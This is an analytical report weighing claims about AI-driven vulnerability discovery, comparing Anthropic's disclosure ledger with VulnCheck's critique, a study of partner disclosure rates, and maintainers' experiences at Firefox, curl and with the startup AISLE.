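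The 0.5% figure makes Anthropic's contribution look smaller than it was. The CVE catalogue covers so much minor software, including plugins for the website builder WordPress, that even a very productive team would find only a small share of the vulnerabilities in it. In Mosk's data, the average researcher gets credit for fewer than two vulnerabilities a year. But 442 is far below both the "thousands" of April and the 37,966 candidates on the November dashboard.

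Anthropic's own count of CVEs is lower than Garrity's. Anthropic says its ledger findings have received 230 CVEs, but its dashboard lists only about 95 of them because it omits any whose disclosure window is still open. The two counts cover different work. None of the Firefox flaws from VulnCheck's April list is among the 95, and Garrity's search of kernel commits may explain more of the difference, because Anthropic names only two CVEs in the Linux kernel. The ledger alone therefore understates how much of Anthropic's work is on the public record.

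### Two exploited flaws

VulnCheck also keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. By November, it contained two of the 442, or 0.45%. One was a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets a stranger read a site's database. VulnCheck saw attackers try it against its own decoy servers.

Garrity treats the low number as evidence against what he calls "the danger narrative". One problem with this is timing. At least 316 of the 442 CVEs joined his list after late July, and attackers often take months to use a published flaw. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median delay of 80 days between publication and the first known exploitation for flaws newly exploited in the first half of the year. It also reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. The lower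 rate for Anthropic's flaws may rise as they age.

The other problem is that Anthropic was warning about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos Preview, and the attackers did not have that model. When a defender finds a flaw first and the maintainers fix it before publication, one would hope for a low rate of exploitation. That low rate doesn't show that the flaw would have been useless to an attacker who found it first.

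### 217 fixes or 629?

VulnCheck's most widely repeated figure is that maintainers had fixed only 217 of Anthropic's findings after seven months. Anthropic's dashboard gave 629 on the same day. The two figures have differed since the ledger opened:

| Dashboard update | "Fixed" in the ledger | "Patched upstream" on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 27 | 97 |
| 26 August | 202 | 421 |
| 2 November | 217 | 629 |

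Cornelißen reads the 217 as the part of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. In its glossary, Anthropic defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after the report was sent, but does not define "fixed". Most likely, an entry becomes "fixed" only once Anthropic has revealed which flaw it describes. The ledger names a project only after the disclosure window closes, and in September Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 fixed entries (there were 113). A flaw that maintainers have patched but Anthropic has not yet revealed would still appear as "disclosed".

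Users need time to install a patch before Anthropic reveals the flaw it fixes. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* quotes a policy of generally waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. But this delay can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard already counted 421 patches on 26 August, and 45 days after that was 10 October. If Anthropic had revealed all of these flaws on time, the November ledger should have shown about 421 fixes, minus any duplicates, but it showed 217. Anthropic has not said why about 200 patched flaws were still hidden.

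VulnCheck's statement that Anthropic had recorded "just 15 additional fixes" since September is therefore correct about the ledger but misleading about the software. Maintainers patched roughly another 208 flaws in that time, but publication had stalled. Outsiders can't check the 412 patches that make up the difference between the two totals, so they have to rely on Anthropic's word for those.

The share of findings that have been fixed is low on either count. VulnCheck divides 217 by all 37,966 candidates and gets about 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Dividing Anthropic's 629 patches by its 5,087 reports gives 12%. Cornelißen says his project has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects and that 80% now have a fix. He credits this to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it, which also limits how many he can send. Persuading 15 projects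 to make fixes is probably also easier than persuading 680.

### What remains of the 7,349 entries

The November ledger had 7,349 entries, and VulnCheck describes all of them as "made public". Most of them show little more than a hash and some severity ratings, so the phrase is as easy to misread as Anthropic's "disclosed". The statuses on the ledger were as follows:

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
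| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another Anthropic finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Removing the duplicates and withdrawals leaves 5,276 findings that Anthropic had reported or still planned to report. (VulnCheck also gives 1,670 duplicates in one table, which would leave 5,260, but the statuses add up to the total only with 1,654.) At most about 2,050 of the 5,276 are confirmed, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without outside review. Some may also be duplicates that Anthropic had not found. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, was therefore wrong to write that all 5,276 had been validated as real, unique vulnerabilities.

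The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports Anthropic claims on its dashboard. Outsiders can therefore check one of Anthropic's main totals against individual entries, but they can't tell from the count whether the reports were any good.

In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send its candidates to maintainers at its rate until then, though he acknowledged that triage would rule out many of them. The backlog of unreported candidates grew from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November, although the later figure also includes candidates from other Claude models.

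### Duplicates, withdrawals and the true positive rate

The number of duplicates jumped from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity took the jump as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but a flaw already known outside the company should be marked "withdrawn" instead. The 419 withdrawals also include retracted findings and entries whose text Anthropic edited, since an edit produces a new hash. Other people therefore probably found well under 419 of the flaws first, not counting any cases Anthropic hasn't noticed.

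Other entries in the ledger are better evidence for Garrity's warning. In September, Garrity counted 18 revealed findings, out of a few hundred at most, that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of these patches may have been side effects of other changes, and some of the dates may be wrong. But in at least one case a competitor was clearly faster. According to Garrity, the startup Aisle found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. The CVE record credits researchers from both companies.

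VulnCheck also found it odd that the true positive rate rose to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. But the rate counts duplicates as valid by definition. It is also based on the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, while the duplicates and withdrawals come from the 7,349 ledger entries. Many of those entries were never reviewed, so subtracting the duplicates and withdrawals from the reviewed findings would not correct the rate. Cornelißen adds that the rate covers only about 17% of all candidates.

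Garrity makes a stronger argument when he says that maintainers need to know what share of reports describe a new vulnerability that matters in their project. Anthropic does not publish that rate.

He also accuses Anthropic of shifting the work of validation to maintainers through OSS Scanner, its free service that sends them unreviewed findings. The service is voluntary, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That answers his criticism for projects that sign up knowing what they will get, but signing up doesn't reduce their work. The maintainer of curl rejected more than half of the Anthropic reports he had assessed by early November.

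### How serious did maintainers think the flaws were?

The strongest result in Garrity's series, from September, is that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. These figures cover only the ledger entries that show both Claude's rating and the maintainers'.

The maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, and that figure assumes Claude had also rated high or critical every flaw that they did. Anthropic counts high and critical flaws in its largest claims, so the disagreement affects its totals. In May it projected nearly 3,900 such flaws from its open-source scan, based on the outside firms' ratings. The total is at most about 3,150 if one takes the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical, removes the 9.4% that reviewers judged wrong, and applies the maintainers' 56%.

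That calculation is rough, and Garrity did not say how many findings had both ratings, though there were probably fewer than 200. His sample may also overrepresent serious flaws, because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, which they may do more often for serious ones. If so, they would rate an even smaller share of the flaws outside the sample high or critical.

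The gap may not reflect a general habit of the model, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings Claude rates highest. Such a group will always include many that Claude rated too high by mistake, so a second rater will bring the average down even if Claude rates other findings too low just as often. Claude doesn't call almost everything serious, since in May it rated only 27% of all its candidates high or critical. The 91.5% shows that the findings it does call serious, which are the ones in the headlines, often look less serious to the people who maintain the code.

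Anthropic's explanation is that Claude rates each flaw before the maintainers have commented and without knowing their project's rules. It says the outside firms take this context into account and tend to give lower ratings. But of the 1,868 findings in the dashboard's November comparison, the firms rated 75.5% high or critical, almost the same as Claude's 76.6%. At least for the findings that reached the ledger, the firms do not seem to have applied the maintainers' standards.

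Garrity has complained since June that the ledger omits the CVSS metrics, the individual ratings used to calculate each severity score. They would show whether Claude and a maintainer disagreed about, for example, how much access an attacker needs. The November ledger still gave only the severity labels.

### Other mismatches

Anthropic has corrected some of the errors that Garrity reported. The ledger did not include the FreeBSD flaw from the April post in June, but it did by November. In June, the ledger also showed a CVE for only 14 of the 27 fixed findings, though all 27 had one.

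Other mismatches are harder to explain. In September, Anthropic's main ledger contained 82 CVEs, while its separate list of CVEs had 70. The ledger also contained 77 GitHub advisories, while its separate list of advisories had 49. Garrity wondered whether Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without enough review. Part of the gap may exist because findings and advisories do not match one to one, though nobody has shown that this accounts for all of it. In the November list, for example, three advisories for the remote desktop program FreeRDP each cover the same three findings. Listing each advisory once per finding gives nine entries, while listing each advisory only once gives three.

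Anthropic also fell behind its own timetable for revealing its findings. In early June, ten unrevealed findings were past the 90-day deadline, and by late July more than 150 were. The delays kept outsiders from checking these findings when Anthropic had said they could, but do not make any total wrong.

### Did the partners disclose more flaws?

The ledger covers only Anthropic's scan of open-source software, and Garrity's list covers only flaws credited to Anthropic. Neither is enough to test the claim that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, mostly in their own products. To examine that claim, Mosk, at Queen Mary University of London, asked whether firms with access to Mythos Preview began to publish more vulnerabilities than firms without it.

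He took all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and matched each to the firms whose products it affects. He added 720 flaws that affect Chinese products and are listed only in China's national database. The group with access is made up of 13 organisations. Twelve are launch partners, a group in which Anthropic counts itself, and the other is IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models.

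Because AI tools were improving for everyone, Mosk compared the growth in disclosures at firms with access to the model with the growth at firms without it, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that firms with access went from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while firms without it went from 10 to 15. The first group tripled and the second grew by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 divided by 1.5). This estimate is right only if both groups would have grown by the same proportion without the model.

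In the six months after launch, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more than they would have if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend. Before the launch they averaged 29 flaws a month each, so this amounts to about 36 more. Mosk also ran the comparison in other ways, and the size of the effect depends a good deal on the choice:

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
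| All 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| Only the 27 larger Chinese technology firms | +90% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing for a separate trend at firms with access | +100% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | No effect |

The Chinese firms certainly had no access, but they are otherwise an odd comparison for Microsoft and Google. Five companies, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese firms' flaws. The Chinese firms were also cut off from Anthropic's other models. Mosk checked that the result was not due to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the same month as Glasswing, so the 120% may include some flaws that those models found.

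The 26 non-Chinese firms, which include banks, chipmakers and security companies, could use the newer public models, so the 40% figure may be closer to what Mythos Preview itself added. That figure is less certain. It also covers only April and May, because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them. Measured against the Chinese firms, the effect was also small in those months, at about 27% in April and 68% in May. It could have grown against the non-Chinese firms too if Mosk had been able to follow them for longer.

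The rise began in March, a month before the announcement. Mosk attributes this to early access, since Anthropic said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. But these firms, which Anthropic had not picked at random, may also have already been searching harder. Microsoft, for example, credits its own system and a mixture of models. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar jump in serious vulnerabilities at 21 large software organisations, but it had no comparison group, so it could not isolate the effect of Mythos Preview.

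### Is this enough for ten thousand?

Mosk's main estimate is roughly 470 extra flaws a month across the 13 firms, or about 2,800 by the end of September. That averages a little over 200 per firm, counting flaws of every severity over six months. Anthropic also said that most partners had each found "hundreds", but it said so in May and was counting only high- and critical-severity flaws. Even if all 50 or so partners had matched the average for these 13, which include some of the world's largest software makers, the total would only just have passed ten thousand by the end of September.

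This doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim, because as of May partners had not disclosed most of the flaws, and they may never publish some of them. Mosk considers his estimate a lower limit on what the firms found. But the CVE records can't show how many of the missing flaws are still secret and how many were duplicates or less serious than the model estimated.

The extra flaws were not trivial. Mosk sorted vulnerabilities by how much damage they could do, and the group above the median grew two and a half times. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Memory errors, which AI finds most easily, also roughly doubled, as did mistakes that don't cause crashes, such as missing permission checks.

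The firms' own security teams, which had access to Mythos Preview, accounted for only about a third of the rise, or two fifths if one includes flaws that the firm's advisory credits to nobody. Flaws credited to those teams rose from about four a month at the average firm to 32. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had received no credits in 2024. Some may have come from Anthropic's own researchers. The rest probably came from people using public models, and Anthropic can't claim those for Mythos Preview.

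Established outside researchers shifted to other companies' products. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams with credits from 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the Glasswing firms' software, those who had worked only on that software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the decline may have started before the launch, and the change per person was small, at about one fewer flaw every two years for those who had mainly studied the Glasswing firms' software.

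Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. Firms with access fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, at least about as quickly as before. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still typically shipped fixes within a day. But this evidence covers only flaws that vendors fixed and published. If hundreds of others are waiting in a private queue, they would not affect the measured delay until somebody dealt with them.

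Mosk's results on attackers resemble Garrity's. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms. The number exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. The share fell because the firms were publishing many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Mosk had enough cases to rule out a doubling of attacks, but too few to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The two analyses are not fully independent, because Mosk relied partly on VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws, but he found the same pattern using only the US government's list.

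## How did the reports fare at Firefox and curl?

The maintainers of the web browser Firefox and the data transfer tool curl both published assessments of the flaws Anthropic's models found in their code. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview and wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The same model found one low-severity flaw in curl, and Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. The results differ partly because of the software itself, and partly because of what each project counted and how thoroughly its code was searched.

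### The first 22 flaws in Firefox

Anthropic chose Firefox as a hard test because experts had been searching its code for decades. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce many old Firefox vulnerabilities but might have seen some of them in its training data, so they asked it to find new ones. After twenty minutes, it reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Three researchers checked the bug, and by the time they had reported it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

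A Mozilla researcher then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, without checking each one or knowing whether it mattered for security. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. Mozilla judged 22 of them to be vulnerabilities, including 14 of high severity, and the other 90 to be ordinary bugs. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

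Only about 20% of the reports therefore described vulnerabilities, but Mozilla was pleased with the reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, each security bug came with a minimal test case that let engineers reproduce it quickly, and they began fixing the bugs within hours. Some of the minor findings resembled what fuzzers find, but the model also found kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

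Anthropic announced its count of 22 Firefox vulnerabilities after Mozilla's maintainers had assessed the reports. If it had announced 112 before asking Mozilla, the same work would have looked like a failure.

### 271 fixes and three CVEs

Mozilla next tried an early version of Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities from this first evaluation. A later post, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, gives the ratings:

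| Mozilla's rating | Flaws | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw |
| Moderate | 80 | The flaw would be high, but the victim has to take unusual and complex steps |
| Low | 11 | The flaw is annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash |

Even with a flaw rated high, attackers usually need to combine it with others to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a sandbox. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test how dangerous a flaw is. If AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit the flaw with enough effort. This saves its engineers time, but some of the 180 may be impossible to exploit in practice.

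None of the 271 seems to have a CVE of its own. Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find into "rollup" CVEs, and the Firefox 150 advisory from Mozilla (2026) contains three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because the rollups also include bugs that Mozilla found in other ways. The advisory credits the rollups to Mozilla's staff and does not mention Claude in those entries. It credits three separate CVEs to Anthropic's researchers "using Claude", but those came from reports the researchers had sent a couple of months earlier.

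A search of CVE credits for Anthropic's name would therefore miss all 271. Counting identifiers would also understate the total, since the whole advisory lists 43 but the release fixed more than 350 security bugs. The ledger's 733 identifiers, by contrast, probably cover fewer than 733 flaws.

Outsiders could check only some of this at first. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it published 12 early because of interest in the announcement. One describes a 15-year-old bug in how Firefox handles one HTML element, and another describes a 20-year-old bug. Mozilla chose the 12 partly to show a range, so they may not be typical. Even so, the count of 271 is better evidence than Anthropic's own totals, because the people who counted the bugs also had to write and ship the fixes.

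### What Mozilla's staff contributed

Mozilla had tried finding flaws with older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. After Anthropic's reports in February, Mozilla's engineers built a harness (software that gives a model tools and instructions) on top of their existing fuzzing system. The harness had the model write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, so that it could dismiss those it couldn't reproduce. Many copies ran at once, each searching a particular file.

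Staff chose where to search, removed duplicates, rated the flaws and tested the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code. The harness had used Opus 4.6 to find serious flaws before Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) credits the team's own expertise with helping to find dozens of vulnerabilities beyond Anthropic's first batch.

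Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Besides the 271, the April total includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found internally. The 111 split roughly evenly among bugs found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models in the same harness, and bugs found with other methods such as fuzzing.

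Mythos Preview thus accounted for roughly 308 of April's fixes and the other models for about 37. Mozilla did not say how long it ran each model or on which files, so these counts don't show that Mythos Preview is eight times better. Mozilla also did not report how many findings its engineers rejected, so its posts can't be used to calculate a true positive rate for Mythos Preview at Firefox.

### One flaw in curl

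The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview through one of its projects, and he signed a contract, but he never received access. Instead, someone who already had it scanned curl and sent him a report on 6 May 2026.

The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) pointed out in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that only the AI had confirmed them. According to the notes on its method, the AI had checked each finding by rereading the source code, whereas Mozilla's harness ran a test. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limitations already in curl's documentation.

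The report also described about twenty bugs, with "barely any false positives". Stenberg was happy with these findings, but he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the AI tools he had used before, mainly OpenAI's Codex Security and tools from the startups Aisle and ZeroPath. Over the previous eight to ten months, those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

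Stenberg acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, since the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. He also stressed that he could judge the model only on curl, and that any project new to such tools would probably find a huge number of flaws.

Curl had many flaws besides the one the May scan found. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the project's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low. The October release fixed another 22, and by mid-November the team had 18 more waiting for the release after that. At most one of these 58 is the flaw from the May scan, so people found at least 57 others within about six months. Some may be in newer code, but the scan must have missed many that were already there.

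One of the October flaws was serious enough that Stenberg brought the release forward by a few weeks. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), he rated it high and noted that curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. He wrote in his *Daniel's week* newsletter of 14 November 2026 that Anthropic had found the flaw, but he didn't name the model. So Anthropic's most valuable report to curl came five months after the scan that made Stenberg sceptical.

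### Ten reports a day

By October 2026, AI-assisted reports were arriving faster than curl's maintainers could handle them. In September 2025, the project received three or four security reports a week, which seven maintainers assessed, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Stenberg's *Daniel's week* newsletter of 24 October 2026 records about ten reports a day during one week that month, roughly twenty times the earlier rate.

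In blog posts collected on the page *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg writes that reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that the new problem, "high volume, high quality", was harder. All of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. Many described command sequences or option combinations that nobody was likely to use, but the curl team still had to read them, and the reports were usually far too long.

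In response, curl changed its reporting rules on 26 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, as GitHub issues. Only high and critical flaws stay private. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly rated more than 90% of submissions below high, so the new rule covers most of its work.

Stenberg hoped that more people would help assess the reports, write fixes and look for similar mistakes in nearby code. He admitted that attackers would also get slightly more time to use the flaws. He had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but if curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign one.

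The change made curl unusually easy for outsiders to check. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the team labels every suspected vulnerability "ASSESS" and later changes the label to "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM". Anyone can read the report and object to the verdict. Unlike Anthropic's ledger, curl's issue tracker shows both the full report and the argument about it from the start.

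### OSS Scanner's 45 vulnerabilities

Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, its free scanning service, on 8 October. Like OSS-Fuzz, it accepts established projects that many people or other programs depend on. It mostly excludes new projects and copies of existing ones. It scans each project periodically, and Anthropic describes the reports as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Maintainers get the reports sooner, but have to correct the model's ratings themselves. Anthropic has acknowledged that reviewers who consider a project's rules tend to rate flaws lower than Claude does.

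Stenberg thought joining could be useful because Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw. On 5 November, curl received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl", which Stenberg (2026) quotes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The model had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. It also listed 23 findings as ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 on GitHub over several days to spread out the work.

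VulnCheck published an early count on 9 November, when 34 of the reports were public. The team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. On 18 November, Stenberg gave the verdicts on all 45:

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The number of confirmed flaws fell from six to five, either because the team changed its mind about one or because VulnCheck had included a report from one of the few other people who filed during the same days. The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

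Whether this was a good batch depends on the standard. The model had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. That is close to the 94.2% true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard, though the two are not strictly comparable because the outside firms behind Anthropic's rate reviewed different findings. But only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities, which is below the average for reports to curl in 2026. A company that publishes only the share of reports that identify a real problem leaves out the share that are vulnerabilities, which is what maintainers most need to know.

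The model therefore inflated severity at curl mainly by calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities, while its severity ratings were modest. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to use the word "vulnerability". His team had recently raised its standard for low-severity flaws, so it might have accepted a few more of the 45 earlier in the year.

The reports took a lot of work to handle. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study the long report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the problems still had no fix, and nobody had yet analysed the 23 extra bugs. Stenberg said that, because the findings were so minor, the project might reconsider taking part.

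### Why the results differ

The acceptance rates at Mozilla and curl differ less than the headline counts. Mozilla judged 20% of Anthropic's first 112 reports to be vulnerabilities. At curl, the rate was one in five for the May scan and one in nine for OSS Scanner. (The 112 included bugs that nobody had called vulnerabilities, so a fairer OSS Scanner figure for comparison may be five of 68, or 7%.) The counts differ widely, with 271 at Mozilla and a handful at curl, but the 271 are what remained after Mozilla had done its own sorting.

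Firefox also had more vulnerabilities to find. It is a much larger program than curl, and Anthropic began with its JavaScript engine because that part alone is so complicated. The May scan of curl covered about 178,000 lines. Size can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because the scan found only one of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by November.

The difference in effort is a better explanation for May. Mozilla ran many copies of the model in a system that its engineers had already tuned with Opus 4.6. Stenberg got the result of one initial scan from someone outside the project. A longer search with tools built for curl would probably have found more, but no one has published a test of this.

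Earlier scrutiny, especially by AI, probably mattered too. People had fuzzed and audited both programs for years, but by May curl had also fixed hundreds of bugs that other AI tools had found, while Mozilla had only experimented with such tools before February. The easy bugs may still have been in Firefox when Mythos Preview examined it but already gone from curl. This explanation also has limits, since researchers using AI tools later found dozens more vulnerabilities in curl.

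The type of flaw probably also mattered. Mozilla's three rollups consist of memory-safety bugs, which are easier to confirm automatically than logic errors. Only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would most likely have prevented. For many of the other 67, somebody had to decide what curl should do in an unusual situation.

The projects also have different threat models. A browser has to run code from any website its user visits, so Mozilla assumes that an attacker can choose the worst possible input. Other programs use curl as a library, and their developers choose which options to set. If a problem appears only with an unrealistic combination of options, an attacker usually can't trigger it. The same kind of problem could therefore be a vulnerability in Firefox and an ordinary bug in curl. Mozilla's low rating also includes safe crashes,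 some of which curl might not count at all.

Close collaboration seems to have made the reports more useful. Mozilla told Anthropic early on what kinds of test case it wanted, and later its own staff ran the model. At curl, the closest comparison is Aisle, whose engineers worked with the project for about a year. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published CVEs, more than any other group or person had found in curl, and praises the "skilled humans" behind its findings. This shows that curl still had plenty of flaws for an AI tool to find when people who knew the project checked the results. It doesn't show that Aisle's model was better, because Aisle started earlier and searched for longer.

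The difference in tone probably comes mostly from who did the triage. Mozilla's paid engineers rejected bad findings inside their own system and announced the rest. curl's small team received a list of 45 "vulnerabilities" and had to reject 40 of them in public. Mozilla may have rejected just as large a share, but outsiders can't tell.

Neither project is typical of open-source software. Mozilla has a security team, a fuzzing system and more than 100 people who could work on the fixes, while Heron, the invented image library, has three volunteers. curl is closer to Heron in size, but Stenberg works on it full-time, and the project has had five official outside audits. Both Firefox and curl are written largely in C or C++, so their results are weak evidence of how the models do on, for example, a Python web application.

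Both projects had also agreed to receive unchecked findings, which would be unwise for a project with no time to spare. Many smaller projects have probably had less scrutiny, so a scan might find more serious flaws in them, and their maintainers would have less help judging the results. Many of Anthropic's reports to other projects had received no reply by November, so there are no verdicts on those to compare with Mozilla's or Stenberg's.

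## What did security startups claim, and how could it be checked?

AISLE, XBOW and ZeroPath made the most prominent claims among the startups, and each counted something different. AISLE, whose work on curl Stenberg praised, publishes a list of CVEs. XBOW announced its rank on a leaderboard for people who report security flaws to companies. ZeroPath counted the bugs its scanner had helped fix in curl. All three numbers depend on decisions by people outside the company, which makes them more informative than a count of candidates. However, none of the companies published everything an outsider would need to check its claim fully.

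### AISLE's public list

AISLE, based in San Francisco and Prague, sells an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that AISLE's staff built from the company's list of CVEs, gives the total for July 2026 as 287 CVEs, 134 of them high or critical, in 78 projects. By September, AISLE listed 381 CVEs in 105 projects. Its monthly version of the list shows another 87 in October and 154 more by 20 November, bringing the total above 600. Garrity had credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic by early November.

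Anyone can look up the CVE entries. AISLE's *CVE-2026-75141*, for example, describes a memory error in the video library FFmpeg, names the change that fixed it and credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE as the finder. It doesn't show when AISLE reported the flaw or how much of the work Rogers did himself.

Samples of the list agree well with other organisations' records. An Ubuntu security notice in the database GCVE covers at least four of the seven FFmpeg flaws that AISLE listed in August. The list also has 30 curl CVEs between July and October. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* adds five from 2025, some of which the company had reported under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater". The total of 35 matches Stenberg's count.

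The severity ratings on AISLE's list match the curl team's less well. Eight of those 30 curl CVEs have high or critical scores on the list, but Stenberg wrote in October that curl had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021, apart from the one it was about to fix. So the curl team must have rated at least five of the eight lower. AISLE may not have chosen the scores, because other organisations can add them to a CVE record, but its total of high and critical flaws would be smaller if it used the maintainers' ratings.

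The list also contains small mistakes. In September it listed a flaw in mod_dav_lock, part of Apache's web server, under the encryption library GnuTLS. The mistake doesn't affect the total, and readers could find it only because AISLE published the entries.

### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

AISLE's best-known result concerns OpenSSL, an encryption library whose developers released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026. AISLE (2026) announced that its researchers had found all 12 with AI. The advisory from Mraz and OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, support this by naming AISLE's staff as finders of every flaw.

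| CVE | What could go wrong | OpenSSL's rating | AISLE helped write the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | A malformed encrypted message crashes a program or possibly runs code | High | No |
| CVE-2025-11187 | A malformed key file crashes a program or possibly runs code | Moderate | No |
| CVE-2025-15468 | A program crashes when it meets an unknown cipher | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2025-15469 | A command-line tool signs only the first 16 MB of a file | Low | No |
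| CVE-2025-66199 | A compressed certificate uses up too much memory | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2025-68160 | An output filter writes outside its memory | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2025-69418 | The last few bytes of some data stay unencrypted | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2025-69419 | Reading a name from a key file writes one byte outside memory | Low | No |
| CVE-2025-69420 | A malformed timestamp crashes a program | Low | No |
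| CVE-2025-69421 | A malformed key file causes a crash during decryption | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2026-22795 | A malformed key file causes a crash while a program reads it | Low | No |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Malformed signed data crashes a program | Low | No |

Mraz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, said in a statement on AISLE's website that AISLE had disclosed all 12, and he praised the quality of its reports. AISLE says it also found six other problems, which the maintainers fixed before the faulty code was released. Those six never got a CVE, so the figure of 12 slightly understates AISLE's contribution.

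Ten of the 12 were low severity. OpenSSL rated the most serious one high, while the US standards agency NIST rated it critical, at 9.8 out of 10.

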